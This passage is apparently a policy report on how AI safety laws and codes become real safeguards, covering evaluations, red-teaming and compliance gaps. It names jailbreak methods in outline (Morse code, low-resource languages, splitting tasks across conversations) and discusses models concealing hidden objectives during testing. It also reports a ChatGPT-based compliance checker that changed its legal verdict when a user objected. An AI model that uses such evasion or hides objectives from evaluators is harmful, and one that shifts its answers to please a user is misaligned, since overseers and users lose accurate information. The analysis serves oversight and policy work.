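# Do written AI safety requirements produce working safeguards, and what must evaluations test?

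## How a written requirement becomes a safeguard

AI safety requirements are written statements of what an AI developer, or an AI system itself, must do to keep the system from causing harm. Governments put them into laws, industry bodies into standards and codes of practice, and companies into their own policies and the instructions they give their models. These requirements should lead to safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures to prevent or limit a harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and checks on who may open an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, similarly defines a safeguard as a protective measure "intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm". A measure can fit that definition and achieve nothing, so a working safeguard must also run in the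 system people use and measurably reduce the harm it targets, including when someone tries to defeat it.

An evaluation is a planned test of a model or system that yields evidence about a stated property. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a safeguard fail. An audit is an examination of a company or system against stated criteria by someone other than the team responsible for it. It need not involve testing, since an auditor may only read records, so what an audit shows depends largely on its criteria. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a legal provision under evaluation and verification only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something and identifies what. A duty to audit at fixed intervals does not qualify if it does not specify what the audit examines.

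### What stands between a user and a model

Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from text and generate more of it. In pre-training, according to Bengio and colleagues, a neural network acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, penalise others, and train the model on known attacks so that it learns to refuse. The public usually uses the model as part of a larger system. The company adds a system prompt, text placed before the user's messages and meant to take priority over them. It may also add filters, some of which classify the user's message before the model receives it, while others check the message and the answer together. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that the later check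 has more context, so it can catch a request that the earlier one passed as safe.

Several organisations may write instructions for the same model. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider sets rules that nobody downstream may override, a business building on the model adds its own, and the user's preferences come last. These parties often cannot see everything the others have written.

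### Two translations

A written requirement must come through two translations intact to become a safeguard, and people often treat them as one. In one, lawyers, managers and engineers turn a legal or policy text into something a company builds. They can misread the text, interpret it in their own favour, or run out of time. Regulators commonly address these problems with guidance, inspection and penalties.

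The other translation turns an instruction in ordinary language into model behavior. The model does not share the author's understanding of the instruction. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) points out that a regulator reading "be truthful" draws on social and institutional meanings, while a model responds to statistical patterns from its training. A fine cannot deter a model, and clearer drafting may or may not change its output.

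A company can faithfully copy a legislator's sentence into its system prompt, and the model can still lose track of it in a long conversation. American procurement rules make it easy to overlook this gap between instructions and behavior. Under Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, vendors may show that a model is ideologically neutral by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents. Neumann and colleagues observe that the guidance of December 2025 mentions system prompts under three of its four headings for additional information, all except model evaluations. An official who accepts the prompt as sufficient evidence has checked the company's instructions but not whether the model follows them.

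### One instruction, step by step

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda for AI safety, separates specification (stating the desired behaviour), validation (checking whether that behaviour meets the real need), design, and verification (checking that the finished system meets the specification). For AI products, it helps to divide verification into smaller steps, because a safeguard can pass laboratory tests but be missing from the product. The result is a chain of seven steps: wording, interpretation, engineering, activation in the served configuration, performance in ordinary use, performance under attack, and response to detected failures. The served configuration is the exact combination of model version, system prompt, filters, settings and hosting that users reach.

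Losses compound across the seven steps from requirement to safeguard. If each step independently preserved the protection 90% of the time (an illustrative figure), fewer than half of all requirements would end in a working safeguard (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

Take an instruction that Neumann and colleagues give as an example of system prompt text: "not provide information for creating harmful substances or weapons."

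The wording leaves much open to interpretation. Bleach can count as a harmful substance and a kitchen knife as a weapon, depending on how they are used. A question about weak points in a country's defences against biological attack could come from a health official or an attacker. The requirement also covers only information, so an AI agent that orders the ingredients for a harmful substance without explaining anything might technically comply. An easy way to expose these gaps is to have several people separately judge the same borderline requests against the text and count how often they disagree.

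Next, someone at the company interprets the sentence and decides what it commits the company to. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends changing statements of the form "users are not allowed to" into "safeguards must prevent users from being able to", and stating which threat actors the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them. A company can satisfy the first form with a line in its terms of service. Under the second, a company applying the weapons rule must decide whether its safeguards need to stop a curious teenager or a trained chemist with a month to spare. A failure at this step would show in the internal requirement, which may repeat the original sentence instead of naming a harm, an adversary and a level of protection.

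Engineers then have to build something that carries out the requirement. The easiest option is to paste it into the system prompt, which takes minutes. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, or train a filter on examples of weapons requests. Each of these can fail in a different way. Neumann and colleagues write that the effect of a prompt can vary with phrasing, formatting, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards present. Refusal training can be weaker in some languages than in others. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. To find out whether a component has any effect, testers can run the same requests, reworded and translated, with the component on and then off, and check whether the answers change.

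A good filter protects users only if it is present in the product they use. A company might apply it to its own chat application but not to the interface through which other businesses reach the model, or an update might remove it. A hosting firm might also serve a compressed copy of the model, which runs on cheaper hardware and may behave differently. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that compression changes the deployed system and calls for new tests afterward. Ferrara is concerned with bias, but the same reasoning applies to safeguards. Evaluators therefore need to confirm that the version tested is the version users reach, which outsiders generally cannot do. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reviews the public documentation of 13 providers, seven model developers and six hosting companies, and finds none that lets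 a reader trace a published safety evaluation to the system in service. When the documentation is inadequate, testers can at least send requests to the live product and examine the responses.

In ordinary use, when no one is trying to trick it, the safeguard can wrongly answer a plain request for a nerve agent recipe or wrongly turn away a nurse asking about antidotes. Refusing or blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it is hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with a weapon, and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. The filter then blocks about a hundred harmless requests for every dangerous one it could catch. Testers therefore need to measure both error rates on requests that resemble real traffic.

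A safeguard must also withstand attackers, who adapt their requests to get past it. Bengio and colleagues list several methods: writing the request in Morse code, asking in Swahili, or splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. A filter that reads each conversation alone is unlikely to catch the last of these. Testers report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targeted tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. If one attempt in a hundred works and attempts are independent, an attacker with a hundred tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. So a success rate means little without the attack budget, which is the time, money, skill, access and number of attempts that the testers had. Layering safeguards helps, but less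 than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were unrelated, but a cipher that neither can read gets past both.

Someone will eventually get past a safeguard, and protection then depends on how the company responds. The company may never learn of the failure because it keeps no logs, or it may block the exact phrase that worked but not the method behind it. Fixes made by changing a prompt can take several rounds. xAI reversed an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and OpenAI altered the prompt of GPT-4o after complaints of flattery, but according to Neumann and colleagues both models needed further adjustment. Safeguards can also weaken slowly, which is harder to notice than a public failure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes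 tracking signs such as drifting alarm thresholds and a growing number of exceptions to permissions. To test the weapons rule, an inspector could report a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), time the repair, and then retry the attack with variations.

### Four ways to write the requirement

How much of this chain an inspector can examine depends on what kind of duty the text imposes. The same concern about weapons could appear as any of these:

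| The duty is to | Weapons rule in this form | An inspector can check | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Publish the system prompt and the policy on weapons requests | Whether the documents exist, are current and cover the subject | Whether the model follows them |
| Follow a process | Assess weapons risk and hold a red-teaming exercise before each release | Dates, participants, findings and sign-off | Whether the exercise was any good, or led to a repair |
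| Install a named measure | Run a weapons filter on every message and every answer | Whether the filter runs in the served configuration | How much it catches |
| Reach a measured result | Hold attackers with a stated budget below a stated success rate on a fixed set of tasks | The result, by repeating the test | Harms and attacks outside the test |

Many texts combine different types of requirement. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) classes the European Union's AI Act as process and standards-based regulation. Most of the Act's extra duties for the riskiest general-purpose models are obligations of care, which ensure that monitoring systems exist but not that harm is avoided.

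In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that performance standards, which require firms to achieve a given result, will seldom be feasible for general-purpose AI. The regulator must be able to define the problem in advance and test for it, and it can do neither for a model with countless uses. Firms may also learn to score well on the test without reducing the real problem. Coglianese and Crum think rules that prescribe an exact design would work no better, and they favour requiring firms to manage their own risks under supervision. They do allow for performance standards in narrow, well-defined uses. The weapons rule falls between these cases because the harm is far easier to specify than "unsafe behaviour", but the routes to it are open-ended. Coglianese and Crum also warn against mistaking a broad principle for a performance standard. A duty to be "safe" with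 no measure works more like liability, since its meaning becomes clear only after something has gone wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts and company policies show what is required and what kind of duty it imposes, but not whether anyone complied or whether harm fell. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly describes governance as "an assurance layer, not a behavioral safety score". Theory can explain why a rule might fail and where to look, but not how often it does. Compliance studies can establish whether companies did what a text asks, though studies that rely on public documents miss anything a company did without publishing it. Even full compliance does not show that a rule protects anyone.

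The best evidence on how safety rules affect actual harm comes from field trials in older industries. Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess in detail how the new AI laws affect risk. A field trial can show that a rule reduced harm in the industry studied, but the result may not carry over to AI products, which their makers can alter overnight.

Experiments on models give the clearest evidence on the second translation, because a researcher can add or remove one instruction and hold the rest constant, but each finding applies only to the model and setting tested. In adversarial testing, one successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, while a run of failed attacks proves only that those testers could not get through with that budget. Incidents are especially useful because they come from the served configuration, though incident reports rarely include how often the safeguard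 held. They can still help show which step failed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute judges that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, which suggests that companies left out some safeguards or did not apply them thoroughly enough.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observing a model's behaviour can show that it has some capability, or bound its robustness to specified conditions. They argue that it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They also want evidence from inside the model, but concede that the methods for getting it are not yet mature enough to close the gap. For the weapons rule, this means a tester can show that a model will hand over a recipe,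 but cannot
 conclude from a clean record of refusals that it never would.

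## What current laws, codes and standards require to be written and to be tested

The main European and American texts on AI safety require developers to write a lot down and test some of it, but mostly let them decide what counts as passing. China's standard for chatbots sets both the size of the test and the pass mark. An inspector checking compliance with the weapons rule would therefore do quite different work in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing.

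### The AI Act: thresholds that the provider picks

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models underneath them. Its high-risk rules cover systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A different chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A chatbot that gives out a nerve agent recipe falls mainly under the chapter on models, while software that ranks job applicants falls under the high-risk rules.

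*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them, and bring the remaining risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges this, but for most stand-alone systems it is the provider, who may assess its own conformity without an outside body. Providers must also test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are "appropriate" to the system's purpose. This stops a provider from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results. But a provider could set the mark at 99 per cent or at 80, and anyone objecting to 80 would first have to argue that it is not appropriate.

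In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* also requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and make systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The law therefore covers performance under attack, but it sets no attack budget or success rate and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks.

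Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products is 2 August 2028. The final text gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay (Council of the European Union, 2026). These standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into methods and measurements, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published one standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

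The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), explains that stand-alone systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The scope of this exemption depends on what counts as a substantial modification. For example, a new system prompt may not count, even though it can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model.

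The duties on general-purpose models are already in force. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its hardware secure. The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no official protocols exist, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for these models. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model but does not mention robustness, which Article 15 requires of a high-risk system.

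The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes closer to requiring a working safeguard than anything in those three articles. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of a general image generator can break the law even though the system is not built for either purpose. Under the text that the Council of the European Union published, this happens if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate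 safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. An open question is how many attempts in a thousand can succeed before prevention stops being reliable.

The same amendment gives the Commission's AI Office stronger investigative powers. When a company builds an AI system on its own model, the Office can order access to the system, inspect premises, question staff and appoint outside experts. It can fine a company that refuses up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. These powers would allow the Office to run its own attacks on the product people use, but the amendment does not require it to.

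### The Code of Practice and what a model specification must contain

Article 55 is brief, so most of the detail for general-purpose models is in a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code brings no presumption of conformity, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Chan (2026) notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the Commission expects these companies to explain their approach, for instance by comparing it with the Code. The Code is therefore the benchmark in practice, even for companies that don't sign it.

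Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) write a safety framework that defines their own levels of acceptable risk, and then send the AI Office a report on each model. They do not have to publish a pass rate. In the recitals, they recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. Under Measure 5.1, they commit to safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Article 55 lacks this robustness requirement. The company again defines "sufficiently", but here the AI Office receives its reasoning and can challenge it.

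The Code also requires outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company needs independent evaluators unless it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. That version is the right one for measuring what the model could do if misused, but evaluators need to test the configuration served to users to find out whether the safeguards hold.

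Measure 7.1 requires a company to describe in writing how its model is intended to behave. This description, the model specification, must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. The Code does not specify how much detail to include. Chan argues that the description exists to help the AI Office judge whether a company's mitigations suit the risks, and uses that purpose to work out how much detail is required.

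On this reading, a rule against helping with weapons is too vague unless it makes clear whether the model may give general factual information about them. One sentence can be enough, such as a ban on giving any information, including general facts, about building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The specification must also resolve serious conflicts, such as the one between honesty and withholding dangerous information. It does not have to resolve every conflict. Chan counts more than 800 possible pairs of principles in OpenAI's published specification alone.

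One model can have several system prompts. xAI gave Grok 4 different prompts in its chat application and its developer interface, and only the chat prompt included an instruction to stay non-partisan on certain political questions. Chan concludes that a company must submit the prompts for all of its own products that use the model. The requirement probably doesn't cover prompts written by other businesses, so the AI Office could receive every required prompt and still not know the instructions used in many of the services people use.

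Chan's proposed checklist also includes ways to catch a false or outdated submission. If outsiders have extracted a product's prompt and it is very different from the one on file, the AI Office has reason to question the company. The office can also compare the submission with the company's advertisements, since a firm that markets a model's ability to work alone must have some intentions about its autonomy. These checks help establish whether the description is complete and honest, but they do not test whether the model behaves as described, and Chan does not claim that they do.

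Neumann and colleagues find the same gap in the Code. It treats the system prompt as a meaningful account of how the model will behave, but does not require anyone to check that the prompt has stable effects. It has no mechanism for handling layers of instructions from several companies. It also does not require version numbers, a log of changes, or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, so an evaluator's copy can go out of date before the evaluation ends. They note that the Code ties the prompt more directly to evaluation than the American documents do, because evaluators receive it, but they find both the Code and the American documents out of line with research on how prompts affect models.

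### American texts: publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate, secures its models, and uses outside parties to assess both risks and mitigations. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, broadly the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

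SB 53 leaves almost everything on that list to the company. It does not set a threshold or prescribe a test, and a company could lawfully describe its use of outside evaluators as minimal. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company departs from its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of departing from its framework. The weakness of this approach is that a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less.

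New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed this vague duty about results and brought the law close to California's, with a published framework and duties to report. New York's law is stricter in some respects, but none of the differences requires a company to show that a safeguard works. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, against 15 days for most incidents in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

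Executive Order 14319 is only loosely a safety text, but it accepts a system prompt as evidence that a model is politically neutral. The order sets two principles for models that federal agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and contracts must let an agency that terminates for non-compliance charge the vendor for removing the model. In a December 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget explained that vendors should hand over at least a model, system or data card, a short public document about how a product works. Neumann and colleagues point out that such cards usually omit the system prompt. An agency may also request the prompt, but the memorandum does not explain how to test what the prompt does, although it gives guidance on evaluating a model's outputs for bias.

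They call the likely result a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to meet a principle but the model's behaviour varies between conversations. One policy document they reviewed, Singapore's draft *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on language models, proposes testing how a system prompt affects behaviour, including whether the application leaks data or filters too much. The *Starter Kit* is non-binding guidance, but it covers the effect of prompts on behaviour, which the American memorandum leaves out.

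Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and allow the government to block a dangerous model. None would displace stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A company that failed a test could have its model blocked, but officials would still need to decide what counts as failing.

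### China's pass marks

China has already made that decision for chatbots. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over from it in November 2025 and keeps the same kind of test. The standard is formally voluntary. In practice, companies need to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering such a service to the public, and the security assessment forms part of the filing. They may carry it out themselves or hire someone. TC260-003 set these figures:

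| Test | Questions the provider must keep | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers, across 31 listed risks | At least 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The training data has pass marks too. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96 per cent must be acceptable.

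The standard is far more testable than anything in the European or American texts. Two inspectors reading the same answers should reach nearly the same verdict. It also sets a numerical limit on over-refusal, which none of the other texts do, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

The numbers are less demanding than they look. A service can answer 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse and still pass. Because of sampling error, a service with a true refusal rate of 94 per cent, just below the 95 per cent pass mark, would pass on a random sample of 300 about one time in four. The test also weights all failures equally, whether the service produces an offensive stereotype or usable instructions for a poison.

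The larger gap is in the questions themselves. The provider compiles its own question bank, so it knows the questions in advance and could train the model on them. The pass marks apply to questions as written, and testers do not have to disguise them or keep trying until an attempt succeeds. The subject matter also reflects China's priorities. Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and individual rights. TC260-003 mentions biological and chemical weapons as a longer-term concern but sets no question count or pass mark for them. For the weapons rule, China therefore has a precise test of ordinary use, but that test may contain very few questions about weapons.

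| Text | Must be written | Must be tested | By whom | Threshold | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027) | Risk management records, accuracy levels | Performance and compliance, before release | Mostly the provider | Set by the provider, must be "appropriate" | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Record of adversarial tests, incident reports | The model, including by attack | The provider | None | Same fines, or recall |
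| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework, model report, specification | Risks and strength of mitigations | Provider and outside evaluators, with exemptions | Set by the company | No penalty of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, report before release | Whatever the framework promises | The company | Set by the company | Up to $1 million per violation |
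| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, incident reports | Whatever the framework promises | The company | Set by the company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14319 and memorandum | Model, system or data card, sometimes the prompt | No test of the prompt's effect | Agency reviews documents | None | Loss of contract, removal costs |
| China, TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Question banks, assessment report | Answers, refusals, over-refusals, training data | The provider or a firm it hires | Fixed percentages | Filing can fail |

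### Turning "appropriate" into a number

To know whether its system passes, a European company has to choose figures, as the Chinese committee did. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) shows how, converting the AI Act's high-risk articles into 43 criteria that a computer can check before and after each release. Nine of the criteria concern robustness, eight concern risk management, and the rest cover data, human oversight, bias in outputs and logging. Each check returns pass or fail and stores the evidence under the article it relates to.

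For robustness, the system must withstand at least a declared share of a set of attacks. The formula is

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

where the baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and the floor is a minimum drawn from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. Paul and Nandy do not pretend that the Act contains any of these figures. Their aim is to bring the choice into the open, so that an assessor can dispute it.

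The formula can penalise a company for claiming better performance. Suppose that two companies each tolerate a drop of 2 points and face a floor of 85 per cent. One documents a baseline of 97 per cent, so its threshold is 95, while the other documents only 88, so its threshold is 86. If both systems block 90 per cent of attacks, the first company fails and the second passes. Only a demanding floor prevents this, and no official floor will exist until the standards bodies finish their work. SB 53 rewards modest promises in much the same way.

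Paul and Nandy applied the criteria to two commercial systems and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The automated checks found all eight problems that the auditors had found in a financial advice chatbot, and all four in a marketing text generator. Checking the chatbot took 18 hours of work instead of 72. Some of the findings concern how the systems actually behaved. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 8 per cent got it to give advice it was supposed to withhold, and the company had never run such a test. The marketing system's filter blocked 99.2 per cent of openly harmful text but let through 34 per cent of claims that were technically true but misleading, a weakness that tests using only openly harmful text would have missed.

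The study also shows how a compliant system can become less accurate. The chatbot drew its answers from a library of documents, which staff rebuilt every week. Its rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent over three rebuilds. The model had not changed, and Paul and Nandy think a new document library does not clearly count as the "substantial modification" that requires a fresh assessment under the Act. They propose that each rebuild trigger new tests.

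Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems are a small sample, and that matching an audit shows only that the checks reproduce expert judgment, which could be wrong about what the law requires. They also report that the chatbot's attack results failed the declared threshold but don't give the threshold's value, a strange omission given the paper's subject. Still, their approach turns "appropriate" into a result that others can repeat.

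Most companies looking for help with the EU AI Act will find simple compliance checkers, which offer to tell a company where it stands under the Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public ones, the most popular of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Ten of the 12 cover the articles on prohibited and high-risk uses, which a questionnaire can handle by asking what the system is for. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, and four cover Article 15, on robustness. The six tools that adapt their questions to earlier answers, including the European Commission's own, help a company find out that it has duties but cover none of Articles 9 to 15, which include the duties that require testing.

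The reports are also hard to act on. Tao and colleagues ran six invented systems through eight questionnaire tools and collected 48 reports. On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is justified because the answer can depend on facts that the tool lacks, but the reports often didn't identify the missing fact. Words like "must" and "should" usually appeared in sentences that stated a legal duty without giving a step that a developer could take. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers made sense or were consistent.

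Several of these tools offer only risk classification, and Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the correct legal answer in every case, but some mistakes were clear. One tool treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns police use in public places, and a user could continue only by giving an inaccurate answer. A tool built on ChatGPT classified the same system as prohibited with one underlying model and as high-risk with another. In a separate conversation, it changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected.

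## Why rules can be satisfied without protecting anyone

Words like "appropriate" let a company decide much of what the law requires of it. Long before anyone regulated AI, scholars of employment law, privacy law and corporate crime described how companies can comply with such rules, sometimes at great expense, while the harm continues. Clearer wording would fix only some of the problems they describe, so it matters what causes each one. There is also a serious case for rules that require plans and records.

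### Who decides what "appropriate" means

The sociologist Lauren Edelman wanted to know why American workplaces remained so unequal decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Her *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that formal grievance procedures spread after the civil rights laws made arbitrary management look illegitimate. These procedures can help employees, but a company can also set one up and reject every complaint.

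Edelman's later theory, legal endogeneity, holds that companies end up shaping the meaning of the laws that regulate them. Waldman (2020) sets out the steps in *Privacy Law's False Promise*. A legislature passes a law without defining its central term, as Congress did with "discrimination". Companies' lawyers and personnel managers then have to work out what the law requires. Their job is to protect their employer, so they treat the law mainly as a risk of lawsuits. They write policies, run training courses and open complaints offices, and other companies copy them. In court, judges at first only mention these structures, later treat them as relevant evidence, and sometimes finally accept their existence as proof that the company did not discriminate. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* adds that courts give this recognition to structures that mimic legal procedure.

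In AI, the early steps are easy to find. Providers choose their own thresholds under the AI Act, and companies that sign the Code of Practice define "sufficiently robust" for themselves. The last step, official deference, is harder to judge so early in the Commission's enforcement. Companies can also influence regulators before a rule exists. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that they present evaluations and benchmarks as proactive safety work, which shifts attention from mandatory requirements to voluntary standards.

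Waldman found that rules can fail even when they are clearly worded. Parts of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation are vague. For example, it requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data without explaining how the two differ. But many of its clearer parts require a process, such as keeping records of how a company handles data. A company can buy software that produces the records and change little else.

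Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers and reached a more hopeful conclusion. As Waldman reports, several of these officers treated the law as a minimum and described themselves as stewards of their customers' data. On this view, open wording gives conscientious staff room to do more than a detailed rule would demand. Waldman interviewed engineers, many of whom made privacy decisions ad hoc and put speed first. The two findings are compatible because Bamberger and Mulligan chose recognised leaders in the field, whose work shows the best that open wording permits, and because even a committed privacy officer may have little influence over the people who build the product.

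*Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) makes a different objection, that regulators and firms construct the meaning of open terms together. If so, vague wording should do the most damage where the regulator stays silent. Researchers could check this by comparing successive versions of companies' safety frameworks. Edelman's theory predicts that companies will converge on a common format whether or not their safeguards get stronger, while an active regulator should be able to push the definitions towards measured results. Researchers could also read enforcement decisions and count how often officials cite the fact that a red-teaming exercise took place and how often they cite its findings. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, is a similar study of judges' deference to employers' procedures.

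### When paper is cheaper than protection

A company may understand a rule's purpose and still produce only the paperwork. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, notes that many American laws reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. The outward signs of such a programme, such as a code of conduct and a training course, are easy to copy. Courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a programme works, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore copy these signs to reduce its liability and continue the misconduct.

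The federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec discusses stated that failing to prevent an offence did not by itself show that a compliance programme was ineffective. This is fair, since no programme prevents every offence, but it also means that the most visible evidence of an ineffective programme is not enough to prove it ineffective.

Krawiec thinks most managers want to prevent violations, and attributes the problem to a legal reward that honest and dishonest companies can earn in the same way. Even honest companies have to add whatever structures have become standard in their industry, useful or not, because a court may treat them harshly if they lack one.

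Hiring an outside auditor may not solve the problem. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine a complex activity directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever auditors find easy to check. Under the weapons rule, an auditor might confirm that a red-teaming exercise took place and that a manager signed the report, but send the chatbot no requests.

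All of this assumes that real protection costs more than the appearance of it. *Automated Compliance* (2026) predicts that AI will cut the cost of some compliance tasks, and proposes that certain rules take effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with them. Lower costs would relieve some of the pressure on companies, but they could also make cosmetic compliance more attractive if, for example, a tool can draft a risk assessment in minutes while finding and repairing a weak safeguard still takes weeks.

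Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turn the argument into a mathematical model. An AI vendor decides how open to inspection its product will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. The vendor risks a penalty only when harm occurs and someone has evidence of it. Its best choice is

mitigation = (penalty ÷ cost of mitigation) × (H + Δ)

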